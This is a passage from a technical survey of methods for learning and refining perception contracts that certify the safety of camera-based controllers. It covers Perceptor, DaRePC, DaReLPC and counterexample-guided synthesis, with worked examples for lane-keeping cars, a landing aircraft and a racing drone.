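With 2D features, relaxing the invariant turned eight of the car's unsafe regions into safe ones and cut the average time for a safe region from about ten minutes to just over one. Much of this gain comes from regions that no longer need a contract. On a regular grid, half of the 40 regions lie within 0.6 metres of the lane centre, where V is at most 0.65. One step moves the car by at most 14 centimetres and turns it by at most 0.046 radians, so V ends the step at 0.81 or less, whatever the estimate. With ρ = 1, every estimate in those 20 regions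 therefore preserves the invariant, and the loop can finish in its first round with a contract that permits every estimate. The 20 outer regions are a harder test. If all the inner regions were among the safe regions solved, the 2D contracts succeeded in 18 of the outer regions and the 4D contracts in 13.

The high precision in safe regions needs the same caution. With exact estimates, the car's offset halves about every one and a half seconds, so a successful 20-second drive is mostly spent near the lane centre. A contract that permits every estimate is always correct there when ρ = 1, so a precision of 99.9% reveals little about LaneNet. Precision in unsafe regions is more informative because those contracts have to separate good estimates from bad ones. It ranges from 80% to 89% for the car with ρ = 1. With ρ = 0 and 4D features, it falls to 54%, so those contracts misclassified almost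 half of the new pairs even though they had classified every training example correctly.

Whether 2D or 4D features work better depends on the setting. The 4D contracts did better when the speed could vary, and much better in the crop robot's unsafe regions, where the 2D version solved only 4 of 11. At a constant speed of 2.8 metres per second, the 2D contracts solved more regions. Since a 4D contract exists whenever the positive pairs lie strictly inside Γ, the failures to find one are probably due more to the search or the solver's numerical errors than to a limit of the logic. Using 4D features also took more rounds in every car experiment, and one region needed 141.

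The contracts are small. On average, a tree for the car has between 1.4 and 4.4 paths from its first test to a final answer, so the learner did not simply memorise thousands of pairs.

Checking a pair against a finished contract takes about 0.003 seconds, and Astorga and colleagues suggest using contracts as monitors during test drives. This requires special sensors to measure the true offset and heading. A car on an ordinary road has only estimates of these, so Mitra and colleagues consider contracts of limited use as monitors.

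### Sizing the contract in one pass

Hsieh and colleagues had already built contracts from an invariant without a refinement loop. Their method divides the states into cells. For each cell, it first fits a linear function from true values to estimates, which captures any systematic bias of the perception module and gives the centre of M(x) for each state x. Gurobi then searches the whole cell for the unsafe estimate closest to the centre of M(x) for its state. The radius of M(x) is that distance minus a small allowance for the solver's numerical error.

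The resulting contract preserves the invariant by construction, so it needs no further refinement. Hsieh and colleagues also checked the contract, the controller and the dynamics with CBMC, a program that verifies C code. This check covers differences between the mathematical controller and its implementation.

For the one-dimensional car with no bias, a single cell covering |x| ≤ 0.8 gives a radius of 0.8 metres, because no larger error is allowed at the edge of the invariant. Dividing each side of the lane into 0.2-metre cells raises the radius to 1.4 metres in the cells next to the centre and to 1.2 and 1.0 in the next two cells out, but leaves it at 0.8 at the edge. Finer cells also improved the contracts for the real lane-keeping car. Dividing its states into 160 cells instead of 40 raised the total computing time from about 5 minutes to 18, but the time per cell stayed at about 7 seconds.

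The data determine each set's centre but not its size. Hsieh and colleagues then measure the share of the module's estimates that fall inside the set. They used at least 300 test images per cell, enough to conclude with 90% confidence that the true share is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one, for the same mix of states and environments. If the fitted centre is an unsafe estimate, the set is empty and the share is zero.

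Astorga and colleagues compared the two methods on the lane-keeping car at constant speed with ρ = 1. They trained on one type of road and tested on three, with the test states spread evenly over each region.

| | Perceptor, 2D | Perceptor, 4D | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with a result | 38 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Seconds per region | 93.7 | 97.6 | 5.3 |
| Safe training pairs included, safe regions | 100% | 99.98% | 94.7% |
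| Safe training pairs included, unsafe regions | 100% | 100% | 50.9% |
| Precision on test pairs, safe regions | 99.9% | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| Precision on test pairs, unsafe regions | 96.4% | 96.6% | 56.8% |

The one-pass method is about 18 times faster and always returns a result, but in unsafe regions it includes only about half of the safe pairs, and in the worst region it includes none. The shape of its sets explains much of this loss. In an unsafe region, some of the module's estimates are dangerous, and the linear fit draws the centre of the set towards them. The radius must then be small enough to exclude them, which also excludes harmless estimates on the other side of the centre. Perceptor's trees can instead follow the boundary between harmless and dangerous estimates.

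In safe regions, the one-pass method includes about 95% of the safe pairs on average and 64% in the worst region. An engineer could reasonably start with this method and run the loop only on regions where it includes too few safe pairs. Splitting the cells further is an alternative, but the number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of values the module estimates.

### Searching for the invariant as well

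In both methods, a person chose the invariant, and a poor choice made good contracts impossible. *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Hsieh, 2023) reports that strict invariants can lead to contracts that few of the module's estimates satisfy, and proposes searching for the invariant and the contract together.

When the invariant is fixed, the learner can respond to a failed check only by excluding the offending pair. If the invariant could change too, the learner could also remove the current state from the invariant or add the next state to it. A counterexample would then present a choice among three remedies, which a positive or negative label cannot represent.

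*Horn-ICE Learning for Synthesizing Invariants and Contracts* (D'Souza, Ezudheen and colleagues, 2017) presents a decision-tree learner for the same difficulty in program verification. Besides labelled examples, the learner accepts implications, which say that if several conditions all hold, another must hold too. A failed contract check can be expressed as the implication that if the contract permits this estimate and the invariant contains the current state, then the invariant must contain the next state. Initial states would still be positive examples for the invariant, and states outside the lane would still be negative examples.

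If some tree agrees with all the examples, the learner finds one in time polynomial in the number of examples. This is hard because a single example can leave a choice open. If the next state lies outside the lane, the learner must exclude either the estimate or the current state, and this can restrict its options for other examples. For the lane-keeping car, excluding an estimate that LaneNet produces would break conformance, so each recorded estimate would have to remain positive whenever the invariant contains the state where it was recorded.

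## Shrinking the environment until the closed loop passes

Perceptor and the one-pass method exclude dangerous estimates from the contract even when the module produces them. Li and colleagues' 2023 algorithm instead fits the contract to whatever the module produces. If the closed loop fails the check with that contract, the algorithm drops some of the environments in which the module is least accurate and refits the contract. The remaining data contain smaller errors, so the new contract is tighter.

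The algorithm is called DaRePC, for data and requirement guided refinement of perception contracts. When it succeeds, it returns a contract and the set of environments the contract covers. Engineers call such a set an operational design domain. For a landing aircraft, it might consist of certain combinations of daylight and sun angle.

### How LearnContract fits a contract

DaRePC's fitting routine, LearnContract, represents M(x) as a ball of permitted estimates. Both the centre of the ball and its radius depend on the true state x. The routine has four steps:

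1. Draw n pairs of a state and an environment from the sets to be covered, using a probability distribution that the engineer chooses.
2. Run the perception module on each pair and record its estimate.
3. Fit the centre by regression, as a function from true states to estimates. If the module always places the aircraft two metres too far left, the centre moves two metres left as well, and the radius doesn't have to cover that bias.
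4. Measure how far each estimate lies from the centre, and fit the radius to these distances by quantile regression.

Ordinary regression estimates an average, whereas quantile regression estimates a level that a chosen share of the data stays below. For a share of 91%, the penalty is 0.91 per metre when a distance exceeds the fitted radius and 0.09 per metre when it falls short, and the fit selects the radius function with the lowest total penalty. Raising the radius slightly lowers the penalty by 0.91 per metre for every point above it and raises the penalty by 0.09 per metre for every point below it, so the two effects balance when 9% of the points are above. The 91% applies to the whole sample, so in some states the ball may contain a much smaller share of the estimates.

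Letting the radius vary with the state can help a lot. If the one-dimensional car's radius matched the true error bound in each state, the check would pass at a glare limit of 0.125, where a single radius failed.

### How many samples the fit needs

The engineer sets a target for conformance, say 90%, meaning that at least 90% of the module's estimates should fall inside M when states and environments follow the chosen distribution. The share measured on a finite sample can overstate the true share. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, limits the probability of an overstatement of ε or more to e^(−2nε²). Setting this probability equal to a small number δ and solving for n gives

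n = −ln δ / (2ε²).

LearnContract aims for the target plus ε on the sample, so that the true share still reaches the target after the allowance for overstatement.

In the landing study, ε is 1% and δ is 0.1%. Since −ln 0.001 is 6.908, n is 6.908 / 0.0002, or 34,539 samples, which the study rounds up to 40,000. The drone study uses ε = 2% and δ = 1%, so n is only 4.605 / 0.0008, or about 5,756. Most of the difference comes from ε, because halving it quadruples the sample size, while reducing δ from 1% to 0.1% increases it by only 50%.

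The formula does not depend on the number of state variables or environment parameters, so a 12-dimensional drone needs no more samples than a one-dimensional car with the same ε and δ. This is because the formula concerns only the share of estimates outside the ball, not the size or location of those errors.

### The loop, line by line

DaRePC takes as input the initial states X₀, the environments E₀, a nominal environment, the safety requirement R and the perception module.

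1. Fit M over all of E₀, and put X₀ in a queue as a single set.
2. Take a set of initial states from the queue. Compute the reachable set from it at each time, with M in place of the perception module.
3. If the reachable set lies wholly outside R at some time, stop. Return this set of initial states and the current environments as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, if the reachable set lies partly outside R at some time, split the initial states in two and put both halves in the queue. Shrink the environments towards the nominal one and fit M again.
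5. If the reachable set stays inside R at all times, this set of initial states needs no further work.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty, then return M and the remaining environments.

Step 3 returns a strong kind of counterexample. If M contains all of the module's estimates, the real state is always in the reachable set. If that whole set is outside R at 40 seconds, for example, then every real run from those initial states is also outside R at that time, in every environment still covered, which always includes the nominal one. Better light therefore can't keep runs from these initial states inside R, and the engineer has to exclude the states or change the controller or the perception module.

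When the reachable set is only partly outside R, the counterexample may be spurious. CEGAR would test whether it is, but DaRePC splits the initial states and shrinks the set of environments in the same step, so it can drop environments when a split alone would have been enough. An engineer could avoid this by first checking the two halves under the old contract, which requires two more reachability computations.

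DaRePC doesn't recheck the sets that pass early against the contract it finally returns. If the left half of the initial states passes in round 3 and the right half forces six more shrinks, the left half is never checked with the final contract. This does no harm if each new ball lies inside the old one, because the old contract already permitted every run that the new one permits. Refitting doesn't guarantee such nesting, although it occurred in a separate experiment in the landing study. Rechecking every finished set with the final contract would remove the doubt.

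### Which environments DaRePC drops

In theory, the shrinking routine only has to produce smaller and smaller sets that converge to the nominal environment. In practice, it removes the environment parameters for which the perception module's estimates are far from the truth. It receives the contract and the perception module but not the reachable set that failed, so it cannot take into account whether the aircraft was too high or too far left. The size of the perception error determines which parameters are removed first, and the requirement R determines when the shrinking stops.

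Shrinking the environment this way can remove the wrong environments. In the lane-keeping contract of the previous section, errors that steered the car towards the centre needed no limit. A light condition that caused only such errors could still be among the first removed, while one that caused smaller errors in the dangerous direction was kept. More generally, Mitra and colleagues say that handling conformance and correctness one after the other is easier to understand, but solving for both together gives more precise contracts.

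Smaller cuts preserve more of the environment but require more fits and checks. In one experiment with the landing system, six shrinks reduced the sample from 80,000 images to 62,638, or about 4% per shrink. On the one-dimensional car with its state-dependent radius, halving the glare limit takes three shrinks and ends at 0.125, while cutting it by 4% each time takes 49 shrinks and ends at 0.135, closer to the exact limit of 0.14.

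As written, the pseudocode draws a new sample for every fit. Twelve failures require 13 fits, which use 520,000 images at 40,000 per fit. They also require 25 reachability computations, since each failure adds two sets to the queue. Images are easy to collect in a simulator but not on a real runway. A variant that needs fewer images, which the landing study used for its 80,000-image experiment, draws one large sample at the start and discards the images from each environment it drops. The sample must start large enough to stay above n until the loop ends.

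### Two studies in simulation

Li and colleagues applied DaRePC to an aircraft that lands using a camera and to a racing drone. Both systems ran in simulation, but with the actual perception code.

| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| State dimensions | 6 | 12 |
| Estimated by the module | position, yaw, pitch | position, yaw |
| Environment parameters | ambient light, sun angle | fog, ambient light |
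| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Refinements | 12 | 23 |
| Conformance of the final contract on its sample | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance along simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Runs inside the certified region that stayed in R | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Runs in dropped environments that left R | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The aircraft follows a reference path at 10 metres per second. The path starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point, 120 metres up, and descends at 3 degrees. R is the series of boxes around this path that narrows towards the runway. If the aircraft leaves a box, it must break off the landing and go around.

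In the perception module, a camera takes an image, a neural network called U-Net finds key points of the runway in it, and a geometric calculation derives the aircraft's position and orientation from where those points appear. A few well-placed points are enough because their true positions on the ground are known. If the network misses them or puts them in the wrong place, the calculation has little reliable data to use.

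The set of certified initial states is small. The aircraft may start anywhere in a box 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 4 metres high, but its course and speed must be almost exactly right. For these initial states, the reachable sets computed with the final contract stay inside R throughout the approach.

One of the 30 test runs stayed in R but left the computed reachable set, which Li and colleagues attribute to the contract's conformance being below 100%. That all 30 runs were safe is encouraging but can't exclude a failure rate of several per cent (the 95% upper limit is about 10%). In the dropped environments, eight of only ten runs were violations. That is compatible with a true violation rate between about 44% and 97%, so DaRePC may well have dropped a fair number of conditions in which the aircraft would have landed safely.

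### Glare and low light

E₀ contained ambient light intensities from 0.2 to 1.2 and sun angles from −0.1 to 0.6 radians relative to the runway, roughly −6 to 34 degrees. The nominal environment had an intensity of 1.0 and an angle of 0. DaRePC dropped much of the intensity range below 0.6 and above 1.15, where the scene was too dark or too bright.

Two regions were less predictable, both with the sun at an angle between 0.25 and 0.4 radians. DaRePC dropped one of them even though its ambient light, between 0.95 and 1.1, was close to the nominal value. Glare from the sun made the runway so bright that the network couldn't detect the key points. In the other region, the ambient light was only 0.4 to 0.6, but the sun added enough light for perception to be reliable.

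DaRePC could keep the dim environment and drop the glare because it divided the environments into small cells and removed them individually. Setting separate ranges for light and sun angle couldn't do this, because any pair of ranges that includes the nominal environment (1.0, 0) and the dim environment (0.5, 0.3) also includes (1.0, 0.3), which lies in the glare. Keeping every environment within some distance of the nominal one would also fail, because (1.0, 0.3) is nearer to it than (0.5, 0.3) is.

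All of this depends on choosing the right parameters. Miao and colleagues, whose runtime correction also depends on this choice, call identifying every relevant factor a complex problem and assume that domain experts name the dominant ones. For example, the landing study's claim does not cover a wet runway that reflects the sun unless its effect resembles that of some light and sun angle already covered.

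### A start that no light can rescue

Li and colleagues also ran DaRePC on a larger set of initial states, three times as long and ten times as high as the certified window. The aircraft could start between 100 and 140 metres up. The loop ended in step 3 with a counterexample.

The algorithm had split the initial states five times and shrunk the environments eight times. The pseudocode always splits and shrinks together, so the five splits are presumably only those that led to this piece. If each split halved its set, the piece is 1/32 of the original. All 30 simulations that started from random states in the piece and ran in the remaining environments left R.

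The controller is a likely reason, since the boxes may narrow faster than it can return the aircraft to the path. Under the published control law, an aircraft 20 metres above or below the path corrects its pitch by only about 0.02 radians, or just over a degree. At 10 metres per second, that closes the gap at about 0.2 metres per second. Even with perfect perception, an altitude error would take about 100 seconds to fall to 37% of its initial value, and the approach lasts only about 230 seconds.

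The splits made the answer informative. The full range of altitudes includes some starts close to the path, so without them the reachable set would have kept overlapping R and the loop would have kept dropping environments. The whole reachable set could lie outside R only after the splits had isolated a group of bad starts.

### A drone with a memory

The drone flies through a sequence of gates in a laboratory, and R is a tube through them. The drone starts inside a cube 2 centimetres wide. The simulator uses neural radiance fields, which learn a three-dimensional scene from photographs and can then render it from any position.

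The drone's perception module is a particle filter, which maintains many guesses about the drone's position. At each step, it moves the guesses according to the drone's dynamics, compares them with the new camera image and keeps those that match best. It then averages these to estimate the position. The drone doesn't need the camera for roll and pitch because an onboard accelerometer can measure them.

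This module doesn't quite fit the notation o(x, e). Its estimate depends on earlier images as well as on the current state and environment, so the same position can produce different estimates depending on how the drone got there. A contract can still cover the module if M(x) is large enough to contain the estimates from every history that leads to x, but the data can only approximate this coverage. Li and colleagues sampled along the reference path, which gives the filter roughly the history it would have in a normal flight. A drone that strays from the path would reach states and histories that the sample hardly contains.

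They also lowered the conformance target to 70% because, they said, this perception pipeline was highly sensitive, so the final contract excludes more than a quarter of the estimates in its own sample. All 20 test flights in the certified environments still stayed inside the computed reachable sets, and the contract contained 93.6% of the estimates from those flights.

DaRePC needed almost twice as many refinements here as it did for the aircraft, and the environments it kept form a rough ball around the nominal one, which has no fog and full light. This simpler shape is plausible because fog and darkness both remove detail from the image, so neither can make up for the other as the low sun made up for dim daylight on the runway. The boundary was also sharper than in the landing study, with 19 violations in 20 flights through the environments DaRePC dropped.

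### Replacing the reachable set by a Lyapunov condition

In 2025 Li and colleagues published a successor, DaReLPC, which keeps LearnContract and the shrinking of environments but replaces the check with a proof of stability, meaning that the system approaches a target set X* and then stays near the path. The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the system is from where it should be, similar to the V for the lane-keeping car.

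The dynamics now run in continuous time, so f(x, y) gives the rate at which the state changes when the true state is x and the estimate is y. M is a Lyapunov perception contract if it contains the module's estimates and satisfies

∇V(x) · f(x, y) ≤ −W(x) for every state x and every estimate y in M(x).

The left-hand side is the rate at which V changes. W is zero inside the target set X* and positive outside it, so V must fall outside X* whichever permitted estimate the controller receives. V is at most some constant c inside X* and greater than c outside it. A system that has entered X* therefore can't leave, since V would have to rise above c, where it can only fall.

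The one-dimensional car has a version of this condition in discrete time. Let V be the size of the offset and X* the set |x| ≤ 0.8. From offset x, the worst permitted error takes the car to 0.5|x| + 0.5r(x), where r(x) is the contract's radius. V falls exactly when r(x) is smaller than |x|. With the car's true error bound as the radius, this means

0.2 + 0.4|x| + 2ē < |x|, or 0.2 + 2ē < 0.6|x|.

The condition is hardest to meet just outside the target set, at |x| = 0.8, where it allows a glare limit ē of up to 0.14. This is again the exact limit, and calculating it required no reachable set or initial states. Like the threshold ρ in Perceptor's relaxed invariant, X* allows small errors near the lane centre.

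Li and colleagues point out that engineers usually design a controller for perfect measurements first, and that the Lyapunov function from that design can serve as an initial guess for V. If the guess is poor, the check can fail even though the system is stable, as can happen with a poor invariant in Perceptor.

### Checking the condition cell by cell

DaReLPC divides the region of interest into a fine grid. In each cell, the tool CROWN computes an upper bound on the rate of change of V over all states in the cell and all estimates the contract permits there. The contract passes if this bound is negative in every cell outside X*.

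CROWN was designed for neural networks and encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions of the inputs. The car example shows its advantage over simpler methods. On the cell from 0.8 to 0.9 metres, interval arithmetic, which bounds each term separately, compares the largest radius, 0.56 + 2ē at 0.9, with the smallest offset, 0.8. It therefore accepts glare only up to 0.12. But the largest radius and the smallest offset occur at opposite ends of the cell, so no single state combines them. Linear bounds preserve how both depend on x and recover the exact limit of 0.14, because everything in this example is linear. For an aircraft the bounds are looser, and the cells have to be small enough to limit the resulting error.

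The condition does not guarantee that the aircraft stays inside the region of interest. V can fall while the aircraft's lateral error shrinks quickly and its altitude error grows slowly, until the aircraft leaves through the top of the region. The proof covers a starting state only if V begins below its smallest value on the region's edge, because V would then have to rise for the aircraft to reach that edge. DaReLPC checks only the rate of change of V, so the engineer has to make this comparison separately.

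### What the landing certificate guarantees

For the landing aircraft, V is half the squared distance from the reference position, in metres, plus 5(1 − cos α) for each of the three orientation errors α. The target set is V ≤ 6.48. This threshold is half of 3.6², from a 3.6-metre limit on position error for which Li and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration.

The target set limits position well but orientation hardly at all. An aircraft exactly on the path could have a roll error of 107 degrees and still satisfy V ≤ 6.48, because 5(1 − cos 107°) is about 6.46. Limiting orientation more tightly would require larger orientation weights in V or a separate condition.

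The guaranteed speed of convergence is also low. Li and colleagues set W to 0.001 outside the target set, so V is guaranteed to fall by at least 0.001 per second. If the aircraft starts 5 metres off the path with the right orientation, V starts at 12.5 and must fall by about 6 to reach the target set, which would take about 100 minutes at the guaranteed rate. The approach lasts less than four minutes, and the guaranteed fall in that time is only 0.23. The real aircraft may converge much faster, and a larger W would prove this if the check still passed. With W this small, the certificate is most useful for an aircraft already in the target set, because it guarantees that the aircraft will stay there.

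Li and colleagues applied DaReLPC to two sets of images. One came from the Gazebo simulator, with the same ranges of ambient light and sun angle as in the 2023 study. The other came from Google Earth and showed Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with ambient light from 0.6 to 1 and snow levels from 0 to 0.4. The nominal environment for these airports was unaltered light and no snow. Here the perception module estimated only the aircraft's position, and onboard sensors such as gyroscopes supplied the orientation.

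DaReLPC found a contract and a set of stable environments for both data sets. The sets were not convex, so conditions between two safe environments were not always safe, as with the glare on the simulated runway in 2023. The Google Earth images bring the method closer to real airports, but an engineer still sets their light and snow as numbers. Li and colleagues limit the method to such "finitely parameterized environments".

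### What the two checks cost and return

DaRePC computes reachable sets over the whole manoeuvre for every group of initial states, so the amount of computation grows with the length of the manoeuvre and the number of splits. But it checks only states that the system might reach from X₀, which made the check feasible for a drone with 12 state variables.

DaReLPC's check has no time horizon. It describes the aircraft by its deviation from the moving reference path, so one pass over the grid covers the entire approach from many different starting states. But the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten divisions per variable, six variables give a million cells and twelve give a trillion. A uniform grid is therefore practical for the landing aircraft but not for the drone, unless the condition doesn't depend on most of the drone's variables.

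When DaRePC fails, it can report a group of initial states, the environments and a time at which the system will be outside R, which an engineer can replay in a simulator. A failed Lyapunov check in DaReLPC yields cells in which V might not fall. The aircraft may never visit those cells, and if it does, V may rise briefly without the aircraft leaving the runway approach. DaReLPC does not return these cells as counterexamples and only shrinks the environments and fits again.

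Shrinking the environment is wasteful when the bound in a cell is positive only because the cell is too large. On the car, interval arithmetic with cells 0.1 metres wide would have rejected every glare limit from 0.12 to 0.14. Cells a tenth as wide raise the accepted limit from 0.12 to 0.138, with the same contract and images. If a few isolated cells fail, an engineer should subdivide them before giving up any environments.

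## Refining a learned model of perception or the state partition

Perceptor, DaRePC and DaReLPC treat the controller as fixed. If the perception module's real errors drive the car out of its lane, an engineer using these methods has to improve the module or claim safety for fewer states or environments. Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, change the controller instead. They first assume perfect perception and search a simulator for unsafe runs. They then add the perception errors from those runs to a simple model of the module and look for a controller that stays safe despite the modelled errors.

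Like a perception contract, the model maps each state to a set of possible estimates. It starts with only the exact estimate for each state, and each round adds estimates, whereas Perceptor's rounds remove them. Ghosh and colleagues do not require the model to contain every estimate the module might output, so the model need not be conformant.

### Fitting the model to unsafe runs

The controller has a fixed form with a few adjustable numbers. One round of the loop has three steps:

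1. **Synthesize.** A gradient-based search looks for values of those numbers that keep the closed loop safe under the current perception model.
2. **Falsify.** A tool called VerifAI runs the new controller in a simulator, with the actual perception module, and looks for unsafe runs. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new run by learning from the earlier ones where a violation is likely.
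3. **Refit.** The unsafe runs join those from earlier rounds, and the method fits a new perception model to all of them.

For the refit, a standard clustering algorithm groups the recorded states and estimates. The method draws the smallest box around the states in each group and bounds the errors inside it by two linear functions of the state. Where boxes overlap, the model allows any error that at least one of them allows. Outside all the boxes, the model treats the estimate as exact.

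The synthesis step assumes that perception is perfect in states the earlier unsafe runs never reached. This is optimistic, because a new controller may take the car into those states. The next search then has to find any errors the perception module makes there.

### A lane-keeping car and an emergency brake

In the lane-keeping study, the car starts up to 0.4 metres from the lane centre at 15 to 25 kilometres per hour. It must stay within 1 metre of the centre and, within 4 seconds, be nearly parallel to the lane and at most 0.3 metres from the centre. The controller computes its steering command as p₁ × heading error + p₂ × estimated offset. The heading measurement is accurate, but the offset estimate comes from a camera and can be badly wrong when the car is away from the lane centre.

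Under perfect perception, the synthesis step chose p₁ = −0.5 and p₂ = −0.8. VerifAI found unsafe runs, although none had appeared in uniformly random simulations. A poster with the same title by Ghosh, Ravanbakhsh and Seshia reports that the loop succeeded in its fifth round, with p₁ = −3.93 and p₂ = −0.63. The final model used data from only 11 unsafe runs.

A false offset turns the car much further from the lane direction under the first controller than under the final one. Suppose the car is at the lane centre and the module keeps reporting an offset of one metre. The steering command reaches zero when the heading error is −p₂/p₁ radians. The first controller therefore turns the car towards a heading about 92 degrees from the lane direction, and the final one towards a heading about 9 degrees from it.

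The braking study uses a neural network that detects traffic cones and uses their size in the image to estimate how far away they are. The car must stop before the cones without braking so early that the car behind hits it. If the estimated distance is above p₁ metres, the controller ignores the estimate and only slows the car to p₂ metres per second. Below p₁, it brakes just hard enough to stop the car within the estimated distance.

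The first controller had p₁ = 25 and p₂ = 7.02. In the unsafe runs, the network estimated that distant cones were less than 25 metres away, so the car braked sharply and the car behind ran into it. The second round produced only a few unsafe runs, all with a broken-down car similar in colour to the cones. After the third synthesis, with p₁ = 16.5 and p₂ = 7.6, VerifAI found no unsafe runs. The final model used 40 counterexamples.

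An engineer using DaRePC would have dropped the confusing colours from the covered environments. Ghosh and colleagues kept them and accepted later, harder braking. Stopping from 7.02 metres per second within 25 metres requires a deceleration of about 1 metre per second squared, while stopping from 7.6 within 16.5 metres requires 1.75, which is still below the study's limit of 2.5.

### What it means when the search finds nothing

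The loop returns success when VerifAI finds no unsafe run within a fixed number of attempts. It returns failure when the synthesis step finds no controller that is safe under the current model, or when refitting leaves the model unchanged.

A model that stays the same after refitting to an unsafe run indicates a problem outside perception. If the controller is safe under the model, and the model's dynamics and safety requirement match the simulator's, an unsafe run must contain an estimate that the model didn't allow, and refitting would add it. If refitting changes nothing, then the dynamics or the requirement don't match, or the controller wasn't safe under the model. The braking study had such a mismatch because its model left out the car behind, so only the simulator could reveal rear-end collisions.

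Success means only that the search found no counterexample, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee safety. If one run in a thousand is unsafe, a thousand independent random runs would have a 37% chance of including no unsafe run. Bayesian optimisation often finds rare failures sooner, but Ghosh and colleagues give no bound on the chance that it misses one. The synthesis step also tests its candidates by searching, whereas Perceptor checks its contracts with a solver. An engineer who needs a proof could take the final controller, fit a contract to fresh data from the whole state region, and check the closed loop with that contract.

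### Splitting states by their effect on the controller

Two recent verifiers keep both the controller and the perception model fixed. Both replace the camera with a neural network that generates an image for each state. If the proof fails for a cell of initial states, the verifier divides the cell but, unlike DaRePC, doesn't drop any environments. A smaller cell produces a narrower range of images, and therefore tighter bounds on what the controller might do.

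*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (December 2025) uses an image model that generates exactly one image per state. Earlier image models also took random numbers as input, so a verifier had to account for every value of those numbers, including values that produced images unlike any the camera records. Removing the random inputs made the bounds on how well a run meets its requirement 1.9 to 69 times narrower.

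An undecided cell can be mixed, meaning it contains both safe and unsafe starting states, or loose, meaning all its starting states have the same outcome but the computed reachable set is too wide to prove it. The algorithm cannot directly determine which kind a cell is, so it fits a statistical model to 1,000 simulated runs to predict the outcome from each starting state.

- If the predicted outcome changes within the cell, the algorithm treats the cell as mixed and cuts it along the dimension in which the prediction varies most.
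- Otherwise it treats the cell as loose. For each dimension it cuts the cell in half, simulates a run from the centre of each half, and adds up the differences between the controller's actions in the two runs. It then makes the cut with the largest total.

A wrong prediction can waste time but cannot produce a false certificate, because every verdict comes from a computed reachable set.

The rule for loose cells helps with variables that a single image does not show. In the CartPole benchmark, a cart balances a pole, and each camera image shows the cart's position but not its velocity. Velocity hardly affects safety within the short test, but it changes where the cart appears in later images. The action-guided rule made 34% of its cuts along the velocity dimension. A rule that always followed the predicted outcome made only 6% of its cuts along that dimension and left 63% of the initial set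 undecided.

The table compares action-guided splitting with halving every dimension at once. Both used the same statistical model to choose which cells to check first.

| Benchmark | State dimensions | Time limit | Undecided, halving every dimension | Undecided, action-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | 400 s | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 400 s | 20.4% | 4.3% |
| CartPole | 4 | 800 s | 21.9% | 8.2% |
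| Braking car | 4 | 800 s | 80.6% | 55.6% |

The remaining 44% for the braking car and 92% for CartPole count as certified, which includes cells proved to violate the requirement as well as cells proved to satisfy it. The proofs cover only 20 control steps, or 2 seconds for the braking car and 0.4 seconds for CartPole.

The certificates hold for the loop with generated images. Simulated runs with these images differed from runs with real camera frames by less than 1% of the state range on three benchmarks, and by 4.5% on the braking car. The differences are small partly because training penalises any image that makes the controller act differently than it would on the real frame. Without that penalty, the difference on MountainCar rose from 0.07% to 3.05%. Changing the controller will therefore probably require retraining the image model. The model also generates only one image per state,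 so it cannot represent changes in light or weather.

### Combining falsification, splitting and backward analysis

Akinwande and colleagues published a verifier in September 2026 that does allow for such changes. Their image model takes the state and a few physical quantities as inputs. In their colour braking study, the only such quantity is the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. For each state, the model therefore covers a set of images, which the perception module maps to a set of estimates, much like the set in a contract. The verifier lets the sun's altitude change arbitrarily between steps, so some of the runs it has to rule out could not happen in reality.

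The car in this study must stop before a stationary obstacle. A grid divides the initial states, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. The verifier first simulates 5,000 samples from each cell. If any of them is unsafe, it marks the whole cell as falsified. For the other cells it applies several kinds of analysis:

- Forward analysis computes the reachable set step by step. If this fails, the verifier tightens the bounds and splits the cell into as many as 36 pieces, all of which have to pass.
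- Symbolic analysis bounds several steps at once, which preserves the connections between them.
- Backward analysis computes the states from which the car could still hit the obstacle, and checks that the forward reachable set at some intermediate step contains none of them.

The table shows how many cells each analysis decided, for an older greyscale image model and for the new colour model.

| | Greyscale | Colour |
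|---|---|---|
| Falsified by simulation | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Proved safe by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Proved safe after tighter bounds and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Proved safe by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Proved safe by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |

Akinwande and colleagues report that they resolved over 80% of the colour benchmark, a figure that includes the falsified cells. They proved 47% of the initial set safe. Almost all of the undecided cells were ones they had not yet analysed after 550 hours on a graphics processor. An earlier verifier left 38% of the cells undecided on the greyscale benchmark.

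Backward analysis proved safety for most of the safe cells in both studies. Splitting cells contributed more than is counted in its own row, because the later analyses can also work on the smaller cells it creates, but finer splitting would not have removed the need for a different kind of proof.

The simulations falsified 35% of the cells, but most of these cells provide little evidence about the camera. About 32% of the initial states are too close to the obstacle for the car to stop, even with perfect perception and full braking at 7.93 metres per second squared. No refinement of the perception model or the partition can make those states safe.

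Akinwande and colleagues tested their image model on simulated frames not used in training. It scored 0.82 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.49 for an earlier model. They have no formal guarantee that the model covers the camera's images. They also replaced the benchmark's perception network with a simpler one that is easier to verify but less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 metres instead of 0.17. Their colour result is therefore a proof about the replacement network, not the original.

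*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* first establishes with statistical confidence that an abstract model covers the vision-based system. It then computes a lower bound on the probability of safety, and finally tests whether the model remains valid in a new environment.

### Refining collisions in a known 3D scene

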